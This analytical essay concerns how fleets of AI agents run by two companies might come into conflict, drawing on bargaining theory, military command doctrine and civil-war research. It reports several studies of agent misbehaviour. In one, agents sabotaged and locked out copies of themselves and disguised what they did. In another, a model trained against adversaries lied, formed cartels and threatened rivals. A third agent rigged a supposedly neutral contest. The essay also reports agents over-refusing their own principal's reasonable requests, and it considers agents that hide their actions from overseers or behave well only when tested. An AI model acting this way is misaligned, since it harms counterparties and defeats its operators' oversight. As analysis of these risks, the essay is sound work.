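There is also good evidence that agents can apply the same written policy differently. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents ambiguous clauses from Amazon's return policy and had them deal with simulated customers. Repeated runs of the same model reached the same outcome only 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, and all four models agreed in just 4.2% of cases. Models also disagreed in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), where three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification and any two agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers.

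*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found nearly the opposite of the retail result. Researchers gave each clinical case to each model ten times, and 11 of 12 models typically made the same recommendation every time, even though physicians disagreed strongly about the cases. The difference may be due to the task, since the clinical cases called for a choice between two options, while the retail agents held a conversation that could end in seven ways. Deciding whether B is an adversary looks more like the clinical task, and deciding what to do about B's late delivery looks more like the retail one, so A's agents might agree that B is an adversary and still differ over how to treat it.

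If they do agree, A should not take this as proof that they are right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that on hard questions, models that behaved consistently across runs were marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases, though about 30% of those marks were mistaken.

### Anthropic's observations on conformity

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes how similar agents' choices can be. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

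In another experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from defecting in any one round but all do badly if everyone defects. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall rewards. If A's agents behaved like this towards B, 50 separate truces could collapse in one afternoon without anyone ordering it.

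In a third experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. B would probably take such traffic for an attack, though each agent was only trying to get its own work done.

These agents shared a model and had much the same context. Anthropic expects more variety outside experiments, where agents will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models, though it still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. A's fleet may be more like the agents in the experiments, because one operator can easily choose one model and write one prompt for every agent. The purchasing agent and the data agent have different tasks, but both receive the same paragraph in a notice about B.

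### Whether loyalty can widen a dispute without an order

An agent might also join the quarrel just because it is loyal to A. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) built 75 test situations in which an agent acts for a principal while a second model plays the counterparty and presses it for secrets or concessions. In one, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000. The agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving in, hinting that its principal is eager, putting the secret in a document, or exposing a third party's confidential information. It can also fail by refusing its own principal's reasonable requests.

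Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 20% of trials on a core set of these situations. Three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing too much, and one fell in between.

Li and Shi also wrote a loyalty prompt, which describes the other party as "an adversarial stranger" whose statements never override the principal's briefing. An operator who gave this prompt to a whole fleet would put every agent on guard against every counterparty before any quarrel began. The prompt tells agents to be discreet and firm, so it would not by itself lead the purchasing agent to attack B. But it could prolong a fight, because B could not persuade the agent that the dispute was over. The prompt also led agents to mistake their own principal for the adversary. In a separate test of 12 such situations, they refused the principal's requests in 9, and a label identifying the speaker reduced this to 3.

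Training can have stronger effects than a prompt. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in a business simulation, though no operator had ordered it to. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped the training. Such training affects every fleet that uses the model.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen examined whether agents side with their own group at all. Chen split small societies, usually of eight agents, into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and kept a log of what it gave and what others gave it. Chen then tested each agent on single decisions, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

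When the agent lost nothing by giving points away, a group label alone typically produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism out of 10. When the agent could keep the points for itself, the label's effect fell to about 2. Adding a history of play then raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect of this history depended on how the group had behaved. When Chen replaced the real log with one in which everyone shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When the agent's own group had favoured outsiders, the agent did too, on all 15 models.

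An even-handed agent can become partisan after reading a log of partisan behaviour. GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in live play, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group had favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after reading such a history.

This suggests that an agent's membership in A's fleet matters less than what it sees A's other agents do. Chen found that one member's generosity did not change how agents treated the rest of its group, and concluded that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour. The purchasing agent may therefore see one colleague's refusal to pay B as that colleague's own decision, but may well stop paying too if it reads that 20 have stopped.

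Some of Chen's results suggest restraint. Five rounds of exclusion, blame and theft by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-5.1. When a member of the agent's own group cheated, most models gave the cheater nothing and treated the rest of the group almost as before. But when two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the others went along, 12 of the 15 models gave less to uninvolved members too.

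Loyalty alone seems more likely to make A's agents guarded, or to make them copy one another, than to make them fight. The evidence is indirect, though. Li and Shi tested one agent against one counterparty at a time, and no agent learned that its principal was in a dispute elsewhere. Chen's agents had no principal and no orders, and favoured or punished one another mainly by sharing points. A direct test would ask a purchasing agent to place a routine order with B and show it a note saying that another of A's agents is in a dispute with B, without telling it what to do about the dispute. Researchers could then compare its conduct with that of an agent that had not seen the note.

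## Central and delegated control of the decision to fight

An agent that sides with A can do B little harm unless A lets it make some decisions itself. Three powers matter here. The power to *open hostilities* covers whether to treat B as an opponent at all. The power to *choose the means* covers how to fight, for instance by withholding payment or revoking access. The power to *make peace* covers when to stop and on what terms. Under *central control*, A reserves these decisions to one point in the fleet, such as its management or an orchestrating agent. Under *delegated control*, individual agents may make some of them.

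Armed forces have had to divide these powers, because headquarters cannot see every skirmish and any patrol can start one. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena, Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. They developed *Auftragstaktik*, in which a commander sets the goal, time frame and resources, and subordinates work out how to reach the goal. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the American version. Under the 1905 field regulations it quotes, officers were to stress the object of an order and "leave open the means to be employed". Delegation saves time, because the officer on the spot need not wait for headquarters to assess the situation. But commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves, and they remain responsible for whatever their subordinates do.

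Other rules limit who may start a fight. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, explains that troops acting in self-defence need to see a hostile act or signs of hostile intent. If a senior authority declares a force hostile, however, troops may attack its members on sight, except those who surrender or are too sick or wounded to fight. This shifts the basis for attacking "from conduct to status", and the rules restrict who may make the declaration. A could likewise allow only its management to declare another party hostile. Until management declared B hostile, the purchasing agent could act against B only in response to B's conduct, such as a failure to deliver its servers.

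American unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units. This is *pre-delegated authority*, permission given in advance so that nobody has to ask for it in an emergency. An operator that copied the American wording would delegate more authority than it intended. A hostile act includes force that directly impedes the mission, and an agent could interpret almost any obstacle created by B as such an act. Self-defence also extends to other American forces nearby, so the purchasing agent might join the data agent's conflict and treat that as self-defence. A would do better to adopt the stricter rule for foreign forces, which American troops may defend only if the President or the Secretary of Defense has authorised it.

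The American rules also let the President, the Secretary of Defense and the most senior commanders permit weapons and tactics that are otherwise restricted, while lower commanders can generally only add restrictions. In a fleet under similar rules, a team could forbid its agents to cancel orders with B, but only management could allow them to revoke B's access. Even with permission, a commander must still consult the intent of superiors to decide what should be done, according to a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that describes authority as the "left and right limits" of a commander's freedom.

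### Four ways to divide the powers

Suppose B's agent cuts off the data feed at 2 a.m. and A's management starts work at 9. What happens in the next seven hours depends on which powers A's management has delegated to its agents.

| Allocation | Speed | Risk of unintended conflict | Ability to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management holds all three powers | No response until 9 | Low | High, since one agreement covers the fleet |
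| Agents hold all three powers | Response within seconds | High | Uncertain, since B may have to settle with each agent |
| Management opens the fight and makes peace, agents choose the means | Slow to start, then fast | Low for starting a fight, higher for enlarging one | Fairly high, if management knows what its agents did |
| Agents open the fight and choose the means, management makes peace | Fast to start, slow to stop | High | High, but only after 9 |

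Waiting for management often does little harm. If A loses 1 for each hour without the feed, it loses 7 by waiting, which is less than the 10 it would lose in a fight. The delay matters more if the damage builds up quickly, for example if B's agent is deleting A's files.

Central control also gets harder as the fleet grows. If 50 agents each refer two questions a day to one manager, and each question takes ten minutes, the manager has almost 17 hours of work a day. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff whom the U.S. Army quotes, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's tasks until he has more than he can perform.

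An agent with all three powers might restore the feed by 2:05. But any agent in the fleet could then start a fight, and one that refused to stop could wreck a settlement, as a faction can in a civil war.

If management decides to fight but its agents choose how, the main danger is escalation. Management may approve some pressure on B and later find that an agent has locked B out of the shared code. Peace is also harder to arrange, because management has to find out what its agents did before it can promise to undo it.

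If A's agents can start a fight but only management can make peace, management has the last word, but nobody can end a fight that starts at 2 a.m. until management starts work at 9. If B has organised its fleet in the same way and each side retaliates once a minute, each will have struck 420 times before either management sees what happened. A could reduce this danger by letting any agent stop fighting, while only management can agree the terms of a settlement.

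For most commercial disputes, the best of these options is probably for management to decide whether to fight and for agents to choose among approved means. Urgent harm justifies a narrow exception. If B is deleting files, for example, an agent should be able to cut off B's access to them, but not to retaliate elsewhere.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

Central control can stop A's agents from starting fights that A does not want, but it can't prevent a fight that A and B each have reason to start. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these problems mathematically. In a *delegation game*, each principal leaves all its choices to one agent. Every combination of the agents' actions gives a payoff to each agent and a separate payoff to each principal. A *control* failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal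 would prefer. A *cooperation* failure occurs when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its principal faithfully.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it is alone on the motorway and 3 if both cars take it. On the seafront, it gets 2 if alone and 0 if both cars go there. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 if one of them took the seafront. If the passengers have the same preferences as their cars, control is perfect and the whole loss comes from poor cooperation.

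Both kinds of failure can result from what agents want or from what they can do, so Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each with a maximum of 1. *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, and is 0 if they are exactly opposed. *Individual capability* measures how close an agent comes to the best response to the others' actions. *Collective alignment* measures how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the whole group, and reaches 1 only if they all want the same thing. *Collective capability* measures how much of the loss from self-interested play the agents can avoid.

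Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best they could have had:

shortfall ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *IA*<sub>i</sub>) + *r*[(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

The sum measures the harm from misaligned agents, where *n* is the number of principals, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the size of principal *i*'s stakes and *IA*<sub>i</sub> is its agent's individual alignment. The square brackets contain the losses from individual mistakes and from weak collective capability (*CC*). There, *w*<sub>max</sub> is the best average payoff the agents could reach, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the worst they could get if each played perfectly for itself, and *w*<sub>ε</sub> is the worst they could get once they also make mistakes. *K* and *r* are scaling factors. With a suitable *r*, the remainder *R* is zero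 if all the agents want the same thing.

Perfect control does not guarantee a tolerable result. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly, yet the only stable outcome is nearly the worst possible for the principals. This can happen even if the agents' preferences are almost identical. They also prove that any of the four measures can change while the other three stay fixed, so A could make its agents more obedient without making them better at working with B's.

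In simulations with random games, the principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment was much easier to estimate from observed play than capability. One reason is that observing agents only together gives no evidence of how they would perform alone, and vice versa. So if A tests its agents only one at a time, it can't establish that its fleet cooperates well.

The model gives each principal exactly one agent, so it fits two companies with one negotiator each better than a fleet. One could adapt it by counting A as 50 principals, one for each agent. These principals all have the same goal, and if every agent shares it, only mistakes and poor coordination can cause losses. But if A scores each agent on its own contracts, the fleet has some of the same problems as a group of rivals.

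### What the centre knows

Reserving a decision to the centre helps less if the centre depends on its agents for the facts. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, study an orchestrator and the agents under it. They call the orchestrator the principal, though in A's fleet the principal would be A. The agents have information that the orchestrator lacks, and they may pursue different goals. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and the gap between the intended and the actual outcome *agency loss*.

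Much of what an agent knows is hidden from its orchestrator, because each agent has read different material, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may reveal little of its reasoning. The orchestrator could try to read everything its agents read and wrote, but it would then lose much of the benefit of delegating.

Hidden actions create *moral hazard*. For example, the data agent might flood B with requests, provoke B into cutting the feed, and report only that B cut it. Management would then decide whether to fight based on the agent's account. Hidden characteristics create *adverse selection*. For example, an agent might behave mildly because it knows A is testing it, and A might then trust it with the power to revoke access.

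Rauba and colleagues recommend the economists' remedy of changing the rules and rewards. In their example, a mine owner cannot see how hard an employee works. A $100 bonus for finding gold motivates the employee to make an effort and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

It's less clear what would work as a bonus for a language model. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimise objectives, so the economists' assumptions may fit models better than they fit people. That supports changing how A trains and scores its agents more than offering them rewards on the job. Much of their evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulations in which models faced replacement or a clash of goals, and a purchasing agent will seldom face either. Their point about hidden information still holds, since an honest agent might not mention the flood of requests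 because it thought them harmless.

### Agents that cannot concede

A principal may also use an agent to give up a power deliberately. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. If the seller knows this, the buyer will struggle to convince him that $16,000 is a final offer. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this too, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the agent gets the house at that price.

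The agent's instructions may be impossible to change in time, or the agent may have incentives of its own. In Schelling's example of the second case, a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

The same tactic could work in the dispute over 100, where A would accept anything above 50 and B would accept any division that gives A less than 70. Suppose two flexible agents would agree to give A 60. A could instead send an agent that cannot accept less than 68, and B could send one that cannot give A more than 52. If both do this, they fight, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

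| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent cannot concede |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is flexible | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 52, B gets 48 |
| A's agent cannot concede | A gets 68, B gets 32 | A gets 50, B gets 30 |

An unyielding agent gains A 8 if B's agent is flexible but loses it 2 if B's agent is also unyielding. The side that visibly commits first to an unyielding agent therefore has the advantage, because the other side then does best to stay flexible. If neither side can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each sends an unyielding agent 80% of the time. They then fight in 64% of such disputes, and A's average falls from 60 to 53.6. Schelling describes the same danger when two people bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

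Deadlock isn't inevitable. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models commitment as a result of the cost of conceding and finds that bargainers familiar with each other agree immediately, though other equilibria in the model involve delay. A and B might count as familiar after 50 dealings.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study a milder form of commitment. Two owners care only about profit, but each may reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales. A manager rewarded for sales produces more, and a rival who knows about the reward produces less in response. Suppose each firm earns 100 when both managers maximise profit. By their equations, if only one owner adopts the sales reward that both would use in equilibrium, that owner earns 112 and the other 64. Each owner therefore has a reason to adopt it, but when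 both do, each earns only 72.

This result depends on firms competing over how much to produce. If they compete on price and sell somewhat different products, each owner wants a less aggressive manager, because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. Both firms then earn more than they would if their managers maximised profit. By the same logic, A gains from a tough agent if B's agents back down from tough opponents, and from a mild agent if B's agents respond in kind.

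All of this requires B to know about the commitment. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, but B can't see A's prompts, and A can rewrite them in seconds. If A's agent merely claims that it isn't allowed to concede, B has good reason to ask for someone who is. Secret orders never to concede are worse, since they risk deadlock without putting any pressure on B. To convince B, A would have to publish the orders and give up the ability to change them quickly, which would also take away some of its power to make peace. An operator that always has a manager available to settle disputes is easier to make peace with, but also easier to pressure into conceding.

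### Three copies of one model with incompatible tasks

Anthropic has tested what can happen when agents hold all three powers, although the agents in its experiment opposed one another. The researchers started three copies of the same model on a shared machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

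Every tested model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. In many episodes, one agent won by locking the others out. In other episodes, agents gave up and refused to escalate further.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. In some runs, though, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first locked the other agents out and only then made peace.

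In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their assignments, which ended the fight. The episode also shows a risk of delegating the power to make peace. If A's data agent made such a bargain with B, it might concede something that A was unwilling to give up.

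The three copies had identical weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and one operator had deployed them all. They still fought as three parties, because their tasks conflicted and nobody had told them which task came first. The agents in A's fleet could fight each other in the same way if A's sales and legal departments gave their agents opposite orders about B.

We can infer little from the experiment about how often this would happen in an ordinary fleet. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour seen in real use, but chose conflicting tasks and gave the agents full access to the shared system. The agents could not have locked one another out without that access.

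Putting one agent in charge may not be enough to centralise control. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams, assigned other groups specific types of team, and in the rest named one agent chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it. These arrangements made little difference, and the games were poor in every case.

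The choice of model mattered more. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents failed to merge most of their proposed code changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged far more, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes.

Those groups had no opponent, and a chief executive might matter more in a dispute. But giving an agent that title in a prompt works only if the other agents defer to it. If A wants its management alone to decide whether to stop paying B, it should also take away its agents' ability to block payments.

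## The comparison with states and armed movements

States have internal conflicts like those between A's departments. Ministries compete, generals want more money than the treasury will give them, and part of the population may oppose a war from the start. Political scientists still learn a lot by treating a state at war as one actor. The argument goes that if a divided state can be modelled this way, so can a fleet, which seems more uniform because all its agents may run on the same model and read the same prompt.

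The argument is only partly right. A state's divisions sometimes affect whether it fights and whether it can stop. A state's ability to fight as one party also doesn't come from uniformity, so a fleet's greater uniformity is only weak evidence that it fights as one.

### Leaders who do not pay for the war

A country's leader may gain more from a war than the country does, or lose less. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A ratio of 1 means the leader weighs the war as the whole country would. A general who keeps much of the plunder, or who wants to keep the troops occupied, has a higher ratio. An elected leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a ratio below 1.

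"Political Bias and War" proves that two countries with unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other for a binding peace. If either leader is biased enough, there may be no payment that prevents war, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Bias is thus a cause of war in addition to the two that Fearon identified, private information and the inability to commit.

A simplified version fits the dispute over 100. Suppose the person who decides for A values a settlement as A does, but bears only a share *s* of A's cost of fighting and gains *b* privately if A fights. Fighting is then worth *p* − *s* × *c*<sub>A</sub> + *b* to that person, while B will still concede up to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No settlement satisfies both if

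*b* > *s* × *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

A's chance of winning has dropped out, so a biased manager is as dangerous in a weak company as in a strong one.

If fighting costs each side 10, a manager who bears all of A's cost must gain more than 20 from the fight before a settlement becomes impossible. A manager who bears a fifth of that cost must gain more than 12. One who bears none of it must still gain more than 10, because B will make concessions worth up to 10 to avoid its own cost. Indifference to A's losses therefore narrows the bargaining range, but the range disappears only if the manager also gains enough from the fight itself.

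A settlement is even harder to reach if both companies have such managers. When each manager bears a fifth of their company's cost, private gains totaling more than 4 are enough to rule out a settlement.

In a war, much of the harm falls on soldiers and their families, who can protest, desert or vote. When A's purchasing agent fights with B and B cuts it off, the agent loses nothing. The harm falls on A's staff, customers and shareholders, who may not learn of the quarrel until the quarterly figures come out. The manager who approved the fight loses out only to the extent that A's losses affect that manager's budget or bonus.

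Agents may also lower the cost of fighting for the whole company. If they cut each side's cost from 10 to 2, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to 4, and a manager who bears a fifth of A's cost needs a private gain of only 2.4 to prefer fighting to anything B would offer. Each fight now destroys 4 instead of 20, so the two companies lose more overall only if they fight more than five times as often, which is possible if a fight takes one click to start.

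A manager's private gain could come from a bonus for disputes won, or from a wish to look tough in front of colleagues. If A leaves the decision to an agent, the private gain could come from the agent's scoring rule. A can remove that gain by scoring the agent on A's total result, but will find it harder to change a manager's wish to look tough.

A may not want to remove the bias, though. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. If both leaders are unbiased, neither attacks. If one leader has a bias of 3, the other country pays 10 to avoid a war, which leaves the first country with 110 and the second with 90. If both leaders have a bias of 3, they fight, and each country can expect to end up with 90. A citizen may therefore prefer a leader who likes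 war more than they do, just as Schelling's buyer prefers an agent who can't raise the offer. When countries choose their leaders without knowing how much a future war would be worth, they sometimes choose leaders so belligerent that war follows.

Jackson and Morelli say that their model breaks the assumption of a unitary actor, and it does in the sense that the country no longer acts on its own interests. But each side still has one person who decides for everybody, and a treaty with that person ends the war, so the country is still a unitary belligerent. B can model A in the same way, as long as it uses the costs to whoever decides for A and not the costs in A's accounts.

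### Movements in which nobody can decide for the rest

An armed movement may have no single person in command. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, many parties and unions fought on the same side. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012) proposes measuring such divisions on three dimensions: the number of organisations in a movement, the strength of the institutions that tie them together, and the distribution of power among them. A movement with ten organisations may be fairly cohesive if a strong umbrella body coordinates them or if one of them has nearly all the weapons.

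Under their rule for counting organisations, an organisation counts separately only if it recognises no higher command, has its own leadership and resources, and makes its own demands. A's 50 agents are therefore one organisation so long as they accept A's authority. If the sales and legal departments each write orders for their own agents and neither can overrule the other, A is closer to having two organisations. The count then also depends on whether somebody above them can impose a common policy and whether one of them controls the payments.

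Members of a divided movement are in what Bakke and colleagues call a "dual contest". They compete with the state on behalf of the whole group and with one another for private advantage. Their competition with one another can drive their conflict with the state. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012) found in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* that movements with more competing factions had more violence against the state, more fighting between factions and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group. When a new faction appeared, the existing ones responded with violence to stay relevant. Two of A's departments that compete for credit could likewise each try to be tougher on B than the other.

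In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), Kathleen Cunningham tested whether such divisions make civil war itself more likely, using annual data she assembled on the internal structure of self-determination movements. She found that war was much more likely to break out, and to be under way in any given year, when the movement was more divided. She explains this with Fearon's two problems. A government facing many factions struggles to tell what the movement wants and what would make it fight. It also can't count on a concession to one faction to restrain the others.

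Division also appears to prolong wars. Cunningham's *Understanding fragmentation in conflict and its impact on prospects for peace* (2016) reports that a civil war is roughly four times likelier to go on for 14 years or more if the government faces three main rebel groups instead of one. In a study of 25 United Nations peacebuilding missions, the UN succeeded in about 63% of cases with a single rebel group and 27% of cases with several.

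One explanation, which David Cunningham developed in a 2006 article on the duration of civil wars, is that each additional group may be a *veto player*, a party that can keep the war going by itself. Suppose three teams at A can each prolong the fight with B. One would settle for 50, another wants 58 and the last wants 66. B will still concede no more than 70, so the range of settlements everyone would accept has shrunk from 20 to 4. Each team would also like to sign last, because once the other two have signed, it can demand nearly everything B still stands to gain from peace. When groups change alliances, or join or leave the war, it becomes even harder to judge who would win.

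These figures probably overstate the effect of division itself. Cunningham notes that repression, battlefield losses and peace talks can all split a movement, so a long and bitter war may cause factions as well as result from them. Governments also make limited concessions to divided movements more often than to united ones, because they can satisfy some groups and isolate the rest. Myanmar's government, for example, negotiated ceasefires with its rebels group by group. Such concessions can calm a conflict, but they seldom end it.

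Findley and Rudloff (2012), in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars*, also found contrary evidence, using a computer model in which combatants could break apart during the war. Fragmentation did not always make the wars longer, and many of them ended in negotiated agreements. A simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions, so this result doesn't refute Cunningham's data, but it is a good reason not to treat the link between division and long wars as a law.

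### Sabotaged settlements

Even a small faction can wreck a peace that the main parties want. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremists who attack during negotiations are acting strategically. The moderates on each side don't fully trust those on the other, and an attack makes them wonder whether their negotiating partner ordered it or chose not to stop it. The strategy works best when that partner looks strong, because people suspect a strong leader of having allowed the attack but forgive a weak one for failing to prevent it.

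Suppose B is 80% sure that A's management wants peace, and then one of A's agents locks B out of the shared code again. B puts the chance of such an attack at 50% if management wants to keep fighting, and at only 5% if management wants peace and has firm control of its agents. If B believes A has firm control, its confidence that management wants peace falls to 29%. If B believes A's control is poor, so that the chance of a stray attack is 40% even when management wants peace, its confidence falls only to 76%.

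An operator will usually look like the strong leader, because everyone knows that A can edit its agents' instructions and revoke their permissions. B therefore has little reason to accept "it wasn't us" as an excuse. An agent that restarts the fight because it is working from last month's prompt damages trust as much as deliberate sabotage would, unless A can show B what went wrong.

A fight confined to one contract does much less damage than a fleet-wide one, which is an advantage of a divided fleet. But that advantage shrinks the longer the fight goes on, and a fight that nobody has the authority to end may last a very long time. In Burundi, 19 parties signed a peace agreement in 2000, but it had no noticeable effect on the war because the two main rebel groups had been shut out of the talks. The larger group signed in 2003, and the other stopped fighting only in 2009.

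A government can negotiate with an armed movement's recognised leader, but it can't make peace with the movement if the members won't follow that leader. Cunningham recounts that in 1976 the leader of a rebel front in Mizoram, in north-eastern India, publicly committed to peace but had to back out because the rank and file refused.

However, a principal that can bind all its agents to a peace doesn't necessarily send them all to fight. The purchasing agent can stay out of the fight over data while A's management keeps the power to end that fight for the whole fleet. States have often done something similar.

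### Trade between enemies

*Sleeping with the Enemy* (Barbieri and Levy, 1999) found that war had no significant effect on trading relationships in most of the cases studied. Most theories of trade and conflict assume that countries at war stop trading with each other.

Statistics on wartime trade between enemies are somewhat suspect. *Trade in War* (2025), a book by the political scientist Mariya Grinberg, points out that the standard datasets often lack figures for this trade, and that some researchers fill the gaps with zeros. Where records exist, direct trade usually drops to very little, but a lot of goods may still reach the enemy through neutral countries, and the figures for direct trade don't include them.

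What governments permitted is easier to establish. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg (2021) examined British committee papers and official lists of banned goods from the First World War. Although the main belligerents were fighting for survival, Britain entered the war with export restrictions on only 20% of the goods it would eventually ban. A year later about half of those goods were still legal, and some legal trade continued until 1 October 1918, less than six weeks before the armistice.

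In a 2004 article, Levy and Barbieri asked why states allow trade with the enemy. According to *Trade in War*, they listed nine factors rather than offering a general theory. Among the factors were trade in goods without strategic value, fear of losing business to third countries, and the wish to keep trade as leverage for later in the war. Grinberg's more definite answer is that a state lets a product through if the enemy would take too long to turn it into military strength, or if stopping the trade would do lasting harm to the state's own economy. Britain at first allowed exports of raw materials because it expected a short war. It also licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry couldn't do without them.

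The expected length and stakes of the war set the thresholds. As a war drags on, products that take longer to turn into military strength start to matter, and the state bans more of them. As the danger grows, the state becomes willing to sacrifice industries it had protected. Britain's lists of banned exports lengthened in roughly this way, and Grinberg found that pressure from domestic interests played only a marginal role. Britain's decision to allow machine gun exports to its enemies at the start of the war doesn't fit this pattern, since few products add to military strength faster.

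More recent wars show the same mixture. In *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (2026), Grinberg notes that Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion, and that Ukraine took seven months to ban direct exports to Russia. But some states break off trade at once, as Britain and Argentina did over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

B could apply Grinberg's test to each of the 49 peaceful dealings. Suppose a monthly sale of server capacity is worth 2 to B, and the dispute is still over 100. If the extra capacity raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point, B loses 1 on average from the dispute but gains 2 from the sale, so the sale is worth continuing. B should stop it only if it raises A's chance by more than two points. Even then, stopping achieves nothing if A can rent the same capacity elsewhere within hours. *Trade in War* likewise argues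 that when neutral countries are free to supply the enemy, a state that cuts off trade suffers most of the loss itself and does the enemy much less harm.

This undermines part of the case for fleet-wide fights. The threat of losing all 49 dealings made both companies keener to settle, but only on the assumption that they would stop trading if they fought. Grinberg makes the same objection to the theory that trade prevents war. If both sides would rather keep trading while they fight, the trade isn't at risk, so it doesn't deter them from fighting.

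B also can't infer from A's unity that all of A's agents will turn hostile. Wartime Britain was a highly unified belligerent, with one government that could declare war, command the army and sign the peace. Yet that government decided, product by product, which dealings with the enemy would continue.

### Where the comparison fails

Uniformity is not enough to make a fleet a single party, though fleets probably are more uniform than states, at least when every agent runs on the same model. The three copies of one model in Anthropic's programming-language experiment fought each other. Britain fought as one party because it had a government that could give orders, raise taxes and punish those who disobeyed, not because the British were alike. To resemble a state, a fleet needs somebody whose decisions the agents carry out, and an operator has means of making them do so that no government has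 ever had.

The most important difference is that A can rewrite its agents' goals by changing a line of text, whereas the Mizo leader had to persuade his fighters, and failed. Old prompts, private notes and slow updates can delay the effect, as they can delay the start of a fight, but these are technical faults that A's engineers can look for, not attempts by the agents to get a better deal.

A can also switch agents off. A rebel commander who makes peace may lose his income, his rank and perhaps his life, so he has good reason to spoil the settlement or to demand a ministry in return. The data agent has no career after the quarrel and no constituency that expects something for its sacrifices, so most of the reasons why factions refuse to sign don't apply to it.

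Armies run out of soldiers, and both sides gradually learn from battlefield losses who is stronger. AI agents can be copied, so if B blocks ten of A's agents, A can start ten more under new accounts, and B has learned very little about how long A can continue. Copying also makes the number of agents meaningless as a measure of strength or division. A movement that splits from one organisation into five has changed politically, but a fleet that grows from 50 agents to 500 overnight may still have one manager and one policy.

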